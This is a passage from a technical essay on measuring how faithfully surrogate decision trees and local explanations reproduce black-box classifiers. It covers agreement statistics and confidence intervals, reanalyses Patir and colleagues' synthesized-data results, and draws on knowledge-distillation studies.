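A constant answer is also an easy baseline to beat. A tree that tests only income agrees with the classifier on all eight inputs without an income and six of the eight with one, or 14 of 16 in total. The tree that also tests savings agrees on the same number, so its skill relative to the income-only tree is zero. The savings test corrects the answer for applicants with only an income but introduces an equal number of errors for applicants with an income and a guarantor. Builders can detect when an extra test adds nothing by comparing each tree with the next smaller one.

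Cohen's kappa, another common correction, compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if the two models answered independently but kept their own shares of each class (*Similarity of Neural Network Models*, 2023). The classifier rejects 10 of the 16 inputs and the tree rejects 12, so the expected agreement is (10 × 12 + 6 × 4)/256 = 0.5625, and kappa is (0.875 − 0.5625)/(1 − 0.5625) = 0.71. Kappa is never lower than skill against the best constant answer, because independent guessing can't beat always naming the black box's most common class. A kappa from one paper is therefore not comparable with a skill from another.

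An overall rate can also hide a difference between classes. The loan tree agrees with the classifier on all ten inputs that the classifier rejects, but on only four of the six (67%) that it approves. Someone who has only the tree's answer needs to know how often the classifier gives the same one. The classifier approves all four inputs that the tree approves, but rejects only 10 of the 12 (83%) that the tree rejects. For an applicant who consults the tree, this means that one in six of its rejections misstates the lender's decision.

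### Comparing probabilities

If the black box returns probabilities, the builder can compare those as well. Write $f(x)$ for the black box's probability of approval and $g(x)$ for the shadow's. The mean squared disagreement is

$$D_\mu(g,f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[(g(x)-f(x))^2\big]$$

Suppose each leaf of the loan tree reports the average probability that the classifier gave to the filtered inputs in that leaf.

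| Applicant | Classifier | Tree | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, savings, guarantor | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0 |
| Income and savings | 0.622 | 0.881 | 0.067 |
| Income and guarantor | 0.622 | 0.269 | 0.125 |
| Income only | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0 |
| No income | 0.007 to 0.119 | 0.046 | 0.002 on average |

Over all 16 inputs, the mean squared disagreement is 0.025. More than a third of it comes from inputs that both models label the same, mainly applicants with an income and savings but no guarantor. For these applicants, the tree makes a close decision look safe. On the 12 filtered inputs, the disagreement is 0.0012, about twenty times smaller.

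Burger relates this measure to the Brier score, a standard way of grading probability forecasts that takes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If events occurred with probability $f$, forecasting $g$ instead of $f$ would worsen the expected Brier score by exactly $(g-f)^2$. This calculation treats the black box's probabilities as correct, so it doesn't measure how well they fit real outcomes.

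The usual baseline for measuring skill on probabilities is a constant prediction. The best constant for the 16 inputs is the classifier's average probability, 0.322, which has a disagreement of 0.101. The tree's skill is therefore 1 − 0.025/0.101 = 0.75. With this baseline, skill equals $R^2$, the share of variation explained, which Bouyahia and Kalogeratos report for their neural trees. They note that a negative $R^2$ means the explanation does worse than a constant.

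Probability-based scores depend on the population of test inputs, just as agreement rates do. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) reports the root mean squared error of local shadows on 50,000 synthetic inputs around each explained input. For a simple classifier of wines, LIME's error rose from 0.009 in the narrowest neighbourhood to 0.848 in the widest. The error of the paper's own method, which replaces LIME's straight line with a bent one, rose from 0.003 to 0.226. The test inputs come from the same kind of synthetic neighbourhood as the method's training inputs, so the result is good evidence that the method fits such neighbourhoods better than LIME does, but weaker evidence about real wines.

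### Two checks on reported figures

Papers often report the accuracy of the black box, the accuracy of the shadow, and the shadow's fidelity. If all three figures come from the same records, they constrain one another. With $a_b$ and $a_s$ for the accuracies, $e_b$ and $e_s$ for the error rates, and $F$ for fidelity,

$$|a_b-a_s|\;\le\;1-F\;\le\;e_b+e_s$$

The left-hand inequality holds because two models that agree on a record are either both right or both wrong, so only the records on which they disagree can make their accuracies differ. The right-hand inequality holds because two different answers can't both be correct, so every disagreement involves at least one error. This is true for any number of classes. With two classes, exactly one model is wrong whenever they disagree, so the disagreement equals $e_b+e_s$ minus twice the share of records that both get wrong.

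If a black box is 84% accurate and its shadow is 80% accurate on the same records, the shadow's fidelity must lie between 64% and 96%, so a reported fidelity of 98% or 60% would be a mistake. The range of 43% to 97% for Sangroya and colleagues' network and lattices was calculated the same way. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* also describes a score for where the observed disagreement falls between its minimum and maximum. If the fidelity in this example were 90%, the score would be (10 − 4)/(36 − 4) = 0.19, which means the disagreement is close to the minimum that the accuracies allow.

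Similar accuracy is poor evidence of fidelity, because two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of records. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) gives a related bound for classifiers that perform almost equally well.

Figures that fail a check, as some in the next section do, are not always miscalculated. The researchers may have measured accuracy on real records and fidelity on synthesized ones, in which case neither inequality has to hold. Rounding can also cause small violations.

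### How many inputs to test

The textbook 95% confidence interval for fidelity is the observed agreement rate $F$ plus or minus $1.96\sqrt{F(1-F)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of test inputs. If a shadow agrees with the black box on 97 of 100 fresh inputs, the interval runs from 93.7% to 100.3%, although no agreement rate can exceed 100%. If the shadow agrees on all 100, the interval shrinks to a single point and wrongly suggests certainty. In simulations of language-model tests, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found that such intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

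They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval,

$$\frac{F+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{F(1-F)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 97 matches out of 100 it runs from 91.5% to 99.0%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends the Wilson interval for yes/no results on small samples. Arawjo strongly advises against the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test inputs, when there are fewer than 100 of them. Both works concern tests of language models, but a list of matches and mismatches is the same kind of data.

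When all $n$ answers match, a simpler rule gives an upper limit on the disagreement rate. If the true rate is $q$, the chance of seeing no mismatch is $(1-q)^n$. This falls to 5% when $q$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30. After 300 straight matches, the builder can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is below 1%. For 99% confidence, the limit is about $4.6/n$. *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (2021) notes that the Wilson interval gives a similar limit. After 300 straight matches, that limit is 1.3%, slightly higher because the interval allows for error on both sides.

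To plan a test, the builder can solve the textbook formula for sample size. Estimating a fidelity of about 90% to within 3 percentage points takes roughly 385 inputs, and halving that margin takes four times as many. These numbers apply separately to every group that matters. If 2% of applicants have a guarantor, a random sample of 3,000 contains only about 60 such people. That is enough to rule out a disagreement rate above 5% in the group only if the two models agree on every one of them. Sampling extra people from the group takes fewer inputs than enlarging the whole random sample, but the builder then has to weight each group by its share of the population when calculating the overall rate.

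All these intervals assume that the inputs are independent. Records from the same hill climb or applications from the same customer tend to be similar, so 1,000 of them may contain much less information than 1,000 unrelated ones. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with groups of related questions, methods that ignored the grouping, including the Wilson interval, gave misleading intervals. The simplest remedy is to keep one record from each climb or customer.

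The intervals also account only for sampling error. If the loan tree matched the classifier on all 300 filtered inputs, the rule of three would put its disagreement rate below 1%. That limit would hold for filtered inputs, but in the population where 30% of applicants have an income, a guarantor and no savings, the disagreement rate would be thirty times that limit.

### Comparing two shadows

To find out which of two shadows is more faithful, the builder should test both on the same inputs. Bowyer and colleagues explain that effects specific to an input, such as its difficulty, then tend to cancel out. McNemar's test uses only the inputs on which exactly one shadow matches the black box, because the others don't help to choose between the shadows. If the shadows were equally faithful, each would match on about half of these inputs.

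Suppose shadow A agrees with the black box on 180 of 200 applicants and shadow B agrees on 170. The strength of the evidence that A is more faithful depends on how those totals arose.

| Only A matches | Only B matches | p-value | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 0.019 | 0.7 to 9.2 points |
| 28 | 18 | 0.14 | −1.7 to 11.6 points |

A leads by five percentage points in both rows, but only the first gives good evidence that A is more faithful. If A and B were equally faithful, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would be unusual, but one at least as uneven as 28 to 18 would not. Readers cannot tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the two totals. The p-values use the "mid-p" version of McNemar's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, and the intervals use a method by Bonett and Price. Arawjo recommends both for small samples.

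### Burger's tests of local shadows

Burger ran three experiments on local shadows to distinguish how well a shadow agrees with its black box from how realistic its training inputs are and from how much its explanation changes.

The first experiment measured agreement at different distances from the explained input. Burger trained a small neural network to separate two interlocking half-moons of points, then picked 50 places where its predicted probability was close to one half. For each place, Burger trained a logistic model (a weighted sum of the features turned into a probability) on 3,000 points randomly displaced around it and tested the model on 4,500 others from the same distribution.

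| Distance from the explained input | Share of test points | Mean squared disagreement | Skill against a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| All | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The shadow was least faithful near the input that it was meant to explain. Its overall score looks much better because the total is an average of the regional scores, weighted by how many test points fall in each region:

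$$D_\mu(g,f)=\sum_k \mu(A_k)\,D_{\mu(\cdot\mid A_k)}(g,f)$$

Here $A_k$ is a region and $\mu(A_k)$ is its share of the inputs. At the explained inputs, the two probabilities differed by 0.19 on average. Training on the network's probabilities instead of its yes/no answers hardly helped. Disagreement in the innermost region was still 0.1093, so the lost information about confidence was not the main problem. A single logistic model has a straight boundary and probably could not follow the network's curved one.

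These conditions favoured a large gap, because all 50 inputs lay on the network's decision boundary and the random displacements were wide for data only a few units across. An overall score can mislead by a factor of two, as it did here, but the experiment does not measure how often this happens.

The second experiment checked whether randomly generated inputs were realistic. Burger took five numerical features from the Adult census data, which Patir and colleagues also used, and added Gaussian noise to real records. About 73% of the generated records broke a physical constraint, usually because capital gain or capital loss was negative. Both values are zero for most people, so symmetric noise makes each negative half the time, and at least one negative three times out of four. Noise that preserved the correlations between features produced no fewer impossible records (73.2%) than independent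 noise (72.9%). Resampling real records from the neighbourhood produced no impossible records.

Preserving correlations did help avoid combinations that are possible but very unusual. In breast cancer data, the average radius and perimeter of cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated. Independent noise put 66% of generated points in sparsely populated areas, compared with 12% for noise that preserved the correlation. For radius and texture, which are weakly related, both methods put about 7% there. A builder therefore needs separate checks for impossible records and unusual ones.

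The size of the problem also depends on the features. One test used six features from the Adult dataset, only two of them numerical, and left out capital gains and losses. LIME's own generator broke physical constraints in 0.2% of the records it produced. Almost all the records contained fractional ages or working hours, but a real person could have these values, even if they are at worst an unusual way to record them.

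In the third experiment, Burger explained 250 predictions of a random forest on these six features, changing only how LIME got its training inputs. The standard method resampled whole records from the 150 nearest neighbours. Other versions shuffled some or all of the features separately, which keeps each feature's values but breaks the links between features. Burger then compared how closely each explanation agreed with the forest on the 50 nearest real records held out from training.

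| Training inputs | Explanations with a different top feature | Mean squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whole records, drawn again | 8.0% | 0.00642 |
| Numerical features shuffled | 16.4% | 0.00641 |
| Categorical features shuffled | 17.6% | 0.00658 |
| All features shuffled | 20.4% | 0.00656 |
| LIME's own generator | 90.0% | 0.01718 |

Shuffling changed the most important feature in 16% to 20% of explanations but left fidelity almost the same as the standard method's 0.00642. Some of this change is due to chance, because redrawing the whole records changed the top feature in 8% of cases. Even so, two shadows can be equally faithful and give different reasons for the same prediction. A fidelity score can't show which reason is right, and there may be no single right answer if the forest combines features in ways that a weighted sum can't express.

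LIME's generator did much worse in both respects, but it differs from the others in several ways, including how far its inputs spread from the input being explained. Burger therefore does not attribute the worse results to any single difference.

### Which lessons apply to global shadows

Burger's numbers are for local shadows, mostly weighted sums, and should not be used as estimates for a decision tree that covers the whole input space. The finding about distance does not directly apply to a global shadow, which has no explained input at its centre. The formula for regional scores still applies because it works for any division of the inputs into groups. If the 16 loan inputs are equally likely, a quarter of them have an income but no savings, and the tree disagrees with the classifier on half of that quarter. It agrees everywhere else, so the overall disagreement is 12.5%. Applicants with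 an income but no savings should be shown the 50% disagreement rate for their group.

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found such a difference between groups for a global shadow, a linear model trained to imitate a neural network that predicts Californian house prices. The training used the middle 80% of the data by income. The linear model's $R^2$ against the network was about 0.65 for that group and for the highest-income tenth, but only 0.289 for the lowest-income tenth. Eshbaugh attributes the drop to more strongly nonlinear behaviour at low incomes. The way $R^2$ is calculated may also contribute, because it divides by the variation in the network's predictions. If those predictions vary less among poorer areas, the same absolute disagreement gives a lower score. Reporting the squared disagreement next to the skill, as Burger does, would separate the two explanations.

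The problem of impossible inputs applies equally here. Bastani and colleagues' tree method draws its extra queries from a mixture of bell curves, which would include some negative capital gains unless the builder excluded them. A tree might then use some of its few splits on people who cannot exist. If the test inputs come from the same mixture, the fidelity score also counts agreement on these impossible people.

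The third experiment closely resembles work by Bastani and colleagues, who repeatedly extracted trees from one forest and got trees with noticeably different splits. The builder of a global shadow should therefore rebuild it several times from fresh queries and report how much both the rules and the fidelity change.

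## Does synthesized data make a more faithful shadow?

Patir and colleagues argue that a shadow trained on a model's data view agrees with the model more often than one trained on the original data. To test this, they trained neural networks on data from five sources and built shadow trees for each network. The trees trained on synthesized data did better on several datasets, but the comparison changes more than one thing at once, and some of the published figures cannot describe the same set of records.

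### The experiment

| Source | Records | Features | What the network predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 100 | 16 | One of seven kinds of animal |
| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | Whether a patient has diabetes |
| Mobile phones | 2,000 | 20 | Price range |
| Income (the Adult census data) | 32,561 | 107 | One of two income classes |
| Purchases | 9,600 | 10 to 75 | Which cluster of customers a person belongs to |

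The purchase data have no natural classes, so Patir and colleagues created classes by clustering the customers. This let them choose the number of products and classes, and the main experiment includes two versions of the data.

For each network they trained one shadow on the original data and another on 10,000 synthesized records per class. These are the results for hill climbing, the random search for confident inputs:

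| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Fidelity, original data | Fidelity, hill climbing | Accuracy of the hill-climbing shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 95.23% | 95.23% | 95.23% | 90.47% |
| Diabetes | 69.48% | 72.72% | 84.41% | 71.42% |
| Mobile phones | 94% | 84.75% | 92.25% | 90.25% |
| Income | 84.24% | 83.49% | 98.66% | 74.5% |
| Purchases, 30 products, 2 classes | 96.35% | 95.36% | 85.17% | 93.70% |
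| Purchases, 20 products, 5 classes | 95.31% | 90.94% | 93.96% | 93.65% |

Hill climbing gave the more faithful shadow on four of the six datasets, tied on animals and did worse on purchases with 30 products. Patir and colleagues suggest that it did worse there because of the larger number of features. They still write that the synthesized-data shadow "consistently" outperforms the other.

The generator is a neural network trained to produce inputs that the target classifies confidently. Its results are in a separate table because the target networks for this method were trained on data scaled to between −1 and 1. Three datasets therefore have a second target network, with its own shadow trained on the original data.

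| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Fidelity, original data | Fidelity, generator | Accuracy of the generator shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 95.23% | 95.23% | 95.23% | 90.47% |
| Diabetes | 74.67% | 80.51% | 81.81% | 74.67% |
| Mobile phones | 94% | 84.75% | 62.74% | 64.25% |
| Income | 84.75% | 83.70% | 93.59% | 76.4% |
| Purchases, 30 products, 2 classes | 96.35% | 95.36% | 71.07% | 70.97% |
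| Purchases, 20 products, 5 classes | 95.31% | 90.94% | 58.63% | 58.68% |

On diabetes, the generator's lead over the right baseline is only 1.3 percentage points. Comparing its 81.81% with the 72.72% from the other network would overstate that lead as nine points. On mobile phones and purchases, the generator did much worse than the original data. Patir and colleagues attribute this to generated records that varied too little and, for purchases, to sparse yes/no data.

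### Features, classes and time

Patir and colleagues also used the purchase data to study how fidelity changes with the number of features.

| Number of products | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, hill climbing | 100% | 85.01% | 81.11% | 75.91% | 67.58% | 52.13% |
| Fidelity, generator | 100% | 72.94% | 71% | 73.08% | 72% | 71.59% |

The perfect scores at ten products are less impressive than they look, because ten yes/no features allow only 1,024 different customers. A few thousand synthesized records could include most of the customers that the network labels confidently. With 75 products there are about 4 × 10²² possible customers, far too many for any realistic number of records to cover.

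Differences between the synthesized records and real customers' purchases may add to the decline. If the search starts from records in which each product has an even chance of being bought, the average starting record contains about half of the 75 products, whereas a real customer probably buys few. The table has no row for a shadow trained on original data, so it doesn't show how much of the decline comes from synthesis rather than from the task getting harder.

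For the number of classes they used 15 products, 1,000 records and the usual confidence threshold of 0.7.

| Number of classes | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, hill climbing | 93.28% | 99.01% | 99.47% | 99.73% |
| Fidelity, generator | 74.71% | 59.625% | 29.032% | 27.99% |

Hill climbing improves as classes are added, which is odd because more classes normally give two models more ways to disagree. Patir and colleagues reason that extra classes don't reduce the information that the network leaks about its boundaries. That could explain why fidelity doesn't fall, but not why it rises. Fidelity may have risen because they synthesized 1,000 records for each class, which would have given the shadow for 15 classes 15,000 training records and the shadow for two classes only 2,000.

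The generator is far quicker at producing records:

| Dataset | Seconds per record, hill climbing | Seconds per record, generator |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.007 | 0.000075 |
| Animals | 0.05 | 0.000127 |
| Purchases, 30 products | 0.02 | 0.00021 |
| Mobile phones | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Income | 0.03 | 0.00004 |

At these speeds, synthesizing 20,000 income records takes ten minutes with hill climbing and 0.8 seconds with the generator, though the second figure almost certainly excludes the time needed to train it. Ten minutes is a short wait for a shadow that someone builds once, so speed is a weak reason to prefer the generator on tables of this size.

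### How strong are the gains?

The paper gives no test-set sizes, but some can be inferred from its percentages. All seven distinct diabetes figures match a whole number of patients out of 154, with the digits after the second decimal dropped. For example, 130/154 is 84.4156%, which becomes 84.41%. A random two-decimal percentage has less than a 2% chance of fitting. A fifth of the 768 patients, rounded up, is 154. The animal figures likewise fit 21 animals, and the mobile phone figures fit 400 phones. Patir and colleagues therefore seem to have held out a fifth of each dataset and, at least for these three, measured fidelity on real records.

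Each shadow matched the network on 20 of the 21 animals, but this tie is uninformative because the sample is so small. The 95% Wilson interval for that score runs from 77.3% to 99.2%.

On diabetes, the shadow trained on original data matched the network on 112 of 154 patients (65.2% to 79.1%) and the hill-climbing shadow on 130 (77.9% to 89.3%). The intervals overlap slightly, but both shadows were presumably tested on the same patients, so a paired test is more appropriate. McNemar's test requires the number of patients on which only one shadow matched, which the paper doesn't report. In the least favourable case, the two shadows never failed on the same patient, so the hill-climbing shadow alone matched on 42 patients and the original-data shadow alone on 24. That still gives a p-value of about 0.03. The same worst-case calculation gives 0.002 for mobile phones. The generator's lead on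 diabetes is only two patients, which would not be significant however the answers were paired.

These tests account for the choice of patients but not for how much the results would change with another network, and the diabetes data suggest that this matters a great deal. Rescaling a feature hardly affects a decision tree, because the tree can move its thresholds to match. Yet the fidelity of the original-data shadow rose from 72.72% to 80.51% when the network was retrained on scaled data, without any synthesized records. That is a difference of 12 patients, two thirds of hill climbing's gain of 18.

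### Figures that cannot share a test set

The share of records on which a network and its shadow disagree must be at least the difference between their accuracies and at most the sum of their error rates. Two rows of the hill-climbing table fall outside this range.

On the income data, the network's accuracy is 84.24% and the hill-climbing shadow's is 74.5%. They must therefore disagree on at least 9.74% of records, but the reported fidelity of 98.66% implies that they disagree on only 1.34%. The generator's figures are also inconsistent, since the accuracies require at least 8.35% disagreement and the reported fidelity implies 6.41%. A plausible explanation is that Patir and colleagues measured accuracy on real people and fidelity on synthesized ones, where the confidence threshold had removed the hard cases. If so, the 98.66% is not comparable with the 83.49% fidelity reported for original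 data. If the accuracies are correct, the hill-climbing shadow's fidelity on real people could be anywhere from 58.7% to 90.3%, so these figures don't show whether it was more faithful than the original-data shadow.

The hill-climbing shadow is slightly less accurate on income than a model that always predicts the lower income class, which contains about 76% of the people in this dataset.

On purchases with 30 products, the two models' error rates are 3.65% and 6.30%, so they can disagree on at most 9.95% of records. The reported fidelity of 85.17% would mean they disagree on 14.83%. If the accuracies are correct, the shadow's fidelity is between 90.1% and 97.4%, a range that includes the original-data shadow's 95.36%. Hill climbing may therefore not have done worse on this dataset, the only one where it seemed to. Weaker evidence suggests that the 85.17% came from somewhere else. The other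 three figures in the row are consistent with a test set of 1,920 customers, a fifth of the data, but no whole number of customers out of 1,920 gives 85.17%.

The Diabetes figures pass both checks but are still inconsistent. With two classes, exactly one of the models is right whenever they disagree. The shadow classified 110 patients correctly and the network 107, so the shadow must have been right in three more of the disagreements than the network. But they disagreed on 24 patients, and 24 cannot be split into two whole numbers that differ by three. At least one of these figures must come from a different split of the data or a different training run.

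This leaves mobile phones and purchases with 20 products as the clearest gains, since their figures pass every check. Diabetes probably belongs with them, because its fidelity figures are consistent with a real test set even if its accuracy figure came from another run.

### Did the generator's shadow always give the same answer?

As the number of products rises from 20 to 75, the generator's fidelity stays between 71% and 73.1%, while hill climbing's falls by a third or more. A shadow that put every customer in the larger class would show the same steady fidelity if that class made up about 72% of the network's answers.

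Other figures are also consistent with a constant shadow. Such a shadow's fidelity is the share of the network's answers that fall in the class it always predicts, and its accuracy is the share of customers who belong to that class. The network is right 96% of the time, so the two should be close, and for 30 products they are 71.07% and 70.97%. With five classes, fidelity is 58.63% for 20 products and 59.625% for 15, so the number of products seems to matter little. The drop to 28% with 15 classes is also expected, because the largest cluster usually shrinks as the number of clusters grows.

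Mode collapse in the generator could cause this. The tree would then need to split on only one or two products, and most real customers have bought neither, so nearly all of them would end up in the same leaf.

This is still an inference, because Patir and colleagues do not report the class shares, and a poor tree whose output sometimes varies could get similar scores. At ten products the generator's fidelity was 100%, which a shadow with constant output can reach only if the network's output is constant too.

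If the larger class does make up 72%, the hill-climbing results also look worse, because the shadow would be less faithful than a constant answer at both 50 and 75 products. At 75 products, its skill against that baseline would be 1 − 47.87/28 = −0.71.

### What the comparison leaves out

The data-view argument is about the difference in inputs between the original-data shadow and the synthesized-data shadow, but the two probably differ in their labels too. Patir and colleagues describe the first shadow as using the data that trained the network, which suggests that its labels were the recorded outcomes. The second learned from the network's predictions, which gives it an advantage in a test of agreement with that network.

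The loan example shows how much labels can matter. Suppose the lender's records contain one applicant of each of the 16 kinds. The classifier rejects those with only an income, but the records show that they repaid. Every other outcome matches the classifier's decision.

| Training data for the loan tree | Fidelity on all 16 inputs |
|---|---|
| 16 recorded applicants, recorded outcomes | 87.5% |
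| 12 inputs above the 0.7 threshold, classifier's answers | 87.5% |
| 16 recorded applicants, classifier's answers | 100% |

With only the first two rows, the result would look like a tie. The third row shows that keeping the real applicants and replacing their labels worked best. Bastani and colleagues had already used this control in 2017, and their trees' gains over it were mostly modest.

The amount of data differs as well. If a fifth of the diabetes patients were held out, the original-data shadow was trained on 614 patients and the synthesized-data shadow on 20,000, 33 times as many. For purchases with five classes, the numbers would be 7,680 and 50,000. More data helps a tree whether or not the extra inputs reflect a data view. The results table doesn't give tree sizes, so the more faithful trees may also have been much harder to read.

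Readers could have judged the scores more easily if they had also seen the fidelity of a shadow model that always predicts the same class, and the spread of scores across several networks with several trees for each.

The method can still be useful to the outsiders Patir and colleagues wrote for, who have no training data and so cannot build a shadow from the original data. A tree built entirely from synthesized records matched the network on 92% of real mobile phones and 94% of real customers, which is encouraging for people in that position. The experiment gives fair evidence that hill climbing can replace missing data on tables with about 20 features, but little evidence for the stronger claim that someone who has the original data should set them aside because the network's data view is better.

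In *Explainability of black box deep learning models and bias detection*, a later thesis from the same institute, Arora (2021) warns that a randomly created dataset may not lead to a good shadow. Arora's remedy is to train a second classifier to identify which synthesized records are good for explanation, and to build the shadow from those.

### Evidence from copying one network into another

Experiments on knowledge distillation are better controlled, because they separate the effects of factors that Patir and colleagues changed together. In distillation, one neural network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Students are not readable, and they can fail for reasons that don't affect trees, so the percentages below do not predict how faithful shadow models will be.

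In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues added artificial images to the student's training data. The images came from a generator trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, so they were more realistic than inputs chosen only for confidence. When student and teacher had the same architecture, more artificial images raised the student's agreement with the teacher on real test images but lowered its accuracy. The student had started out more accurate than its teacher, and copying the teacher more closely removed that advantage. When the teacher was a group of three networks, and so more accurate than a single student, more artificial images raised agreement again and also raised accuracy slightly.

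Artificial inputs improved fidelity, which supports part of the case for synthesis. The improvement was modest, however, and agreement stayed below 80% even with 50,000 artificial images. The kind of input also mattered, since mixing in random noise or photographs of house numbers made students worse on every measure.

Another experiment by Stanton and colleagues comes close to the comparison missing from the shadow-model work. They split the CIFAR-100 training images into two halves and trained the teachers on the first. One student was then trained on the teacher's outputs for that same half, and another on its outputs for the unseen half. Both students had the same number of real images and the same source of labels. The student trained on unseen images was more faithful but less accurate. A likely reason is that a network almost always classifies images it has memorised correctly and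 with high confidence, so its outputs for them reveal little about its errors on other images. A builder who has the original training data may therefore still gain from querying new inputs, though this is a reason to use new inputs of any kind, including those the network classifies with low confidence.

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, varied the labels instead. They trained two students on the same images, one with the true labels and one with the teacher's probabilities, and repeated this with five random seeds. On CIFAR-100, with about a tenth of the teacher's data, the students reached 35.4% accuracy with true labels and 60.8% with the teacher's. With all the data, the gap shrank from 25 points to two. Across datasets, the students that gained the most accuracy from the teacher's labels also tended to gain the most fidelity, although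 fidelity never reached 100%.

Fidelity and accuracy rise together here, but in one of Stanton and colleagues' settings they did not. The results are compatible because a student with little data is much worse than its teacher and can improve by copying it, while a student that is already as good as its teacher has nothing to gain. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also reports that closer agreement between student and teacher does not always improve performance in language models.

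This suggests that new labels on the same inputs can have a large effect on shadow models, especially when data are scarce. Relabelling the original data would therefore be most worth trying for the diabetes shadow, which has about 614 patients. Trees that learn only from the network's chosen class would probably gain less, because Lanzillotta and colleagues found smaller gains when they replaced the teacher's probabilities with its top answer.

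The amount of data has a separate effect. In the same work, the gap between a student's fidelity on its training images and on new ones was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so four times as much data roughly halved the gap.

A high agreement rate may have little to do with copying. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) compared students with networks that started from the same initial weights as the teacher but never saw its answers. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, such a network disagreed with the teacher on 15.3% of test images and a student on 15.1%, so nearly all of the student's agreement would have occurred without copying. With a teacher trained on heavily altered images, the figures were 19.6% and 13.6%, a much clearer effect. On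 images of house numbers, agreement improved significantly for only one of three teachers that differed in their random seed, so the result of an experiment with a single black box would have depended on which seed was used.

### An experiment that would settle the question

An experimenter could break the comparison by Patir and colleagues into steps that change one thing at a time. The income data suit this well because they are plentiful. The experimenter could train the network on only 614 people, as many as in the diabetes case, and keep almost 32,000 for testing. With a fidelity near 85%, the sampling error would be about 0.4 percentage points.

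| Trees to compare | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| 614 real people with recorded outcomes, and the same people with the network's answers | The effect of the labels |
| 614 real people and 614 synthesized ones, all with the network's answers | The effect of the inputs |
| 614 synthesized people and 20,000 synthesized people | The effect of quantity |
| 20,000 people found by hill climbing and 20,000 realistic artificial people | The effect of searching for confidence |

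The published comparison adds the first three effects together. The data-view argument is only about the second and the fourth.

To generate the realistic artificial people, the experimenter could use a method from *Fast, Accurate, and Simple Models for Tabular Data via Augmented Distillation* (2020). It learns to predict each feature from all the others, then starts from a real record and redraws the features one at a time from those predictions. After a few rounds the record is new but still close to the real data, even if the predictions are imperfect. The experimenter could also train another tree on every answer that hill climbing collected, including those below the threshold, to show the threshold's effect.

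All trees should have the same maximum number of questions, so that no method wins by growing a tree too large to read. The experimenter should report each tree's fidelity alongside that of a model that always gives the same answer, as well as the tree's agreement with a second network trained on data about the same people. Stanton and colleagues recommend a similar control, a student that learned from an independent teacher. A tree that agrees equally well with both networks has probably learned what they have in common rather than what is particular to the one it is supposed to explain.

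The experimenter should repeat the whole procedure with perhaps ten networks, each trained on a different 614 people, and build several trees for each network. Trees built for the same network are not independent, so the experimenter should average their results before comparing the methods network by network. A second round with 20,000 people in the training set would show whether any advantage remains when real data are plentiful.

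If 614 synthesized records beat 614 relabelled real ones, and records the classifier is confident about beat realistic ones, that would be good evidence for the data view. Craven's tests of extra queries and the distillation work suggest it is more likely that the labels and the amount of data account for most of the gain. The practical advice would then be to relabel the original data and add realistic inputs, and to use hill climbing when there are no original data.

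## How a high fidelity score can mislead

Suppose a builder tests a shadow on enough fresh inputs from the right population and finds 97% agreement. This supports only the claim that the shadow and the black box usually give the same answers for people in that population. The shadow can still mislead an applicant who wants to know which features count, or an auditor who wants to know whether the lender treats men and women alike.

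### Equally faithful trees with different reasons

Correlated features are a common reason that a high fidelity score misleads. Suppose that, among the people who apply to the lender, everyone with an income has a phone contract and nobody else does. A tree that splits on phone contract then gives each applicant the same answer as a tree that splits on income, so both trees have the same fidelity. But people without an income could wrongly conclude from the phone tree that getting a phone contract would help them, when the classifier ignores phone contracts.

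The classifier rejects an applicant who has a phone contract, savings and a guarantor but no income, while the phone tree approves the same applicant. A fidelity test on real applicants would miss this disagreement because nobody in this population has that combination of features.

This remedy makes little sense for some features. A breast cancer dataset records the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei. If a nucleus is circular, "is the radius above 10?" and "is the perimeter above 62.8?" always have the same answer. A builder could query the classifier about a nucleus with a large radius and a tiny perimeter, but would learn nothing about patients from the answer. It is more honest to treat the three features as one, the size of the nucleus, and to tell readers that the tree's choice among them is arbitrary.

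Burger's shuffling test found a similar pattern in local shadows, whose top feature often changed while fidelity hardly moved.

### Would a question survive fresh data?

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, developed a test that a builder can apply to each question while growing a tree:

1. Make up inputs by slightly altering the real records that reach the node, and query the black box on them.
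2. Compute the Gini gain of every candidate question and find the best.
3. For each rival, estimate the chance that a fresh sample of the same size would put it ahead.
4. Add up these chances. If the total is below a limit, such as 10%, accept the question.
5. Otherwise query more inputs and try again, up to a maximum.

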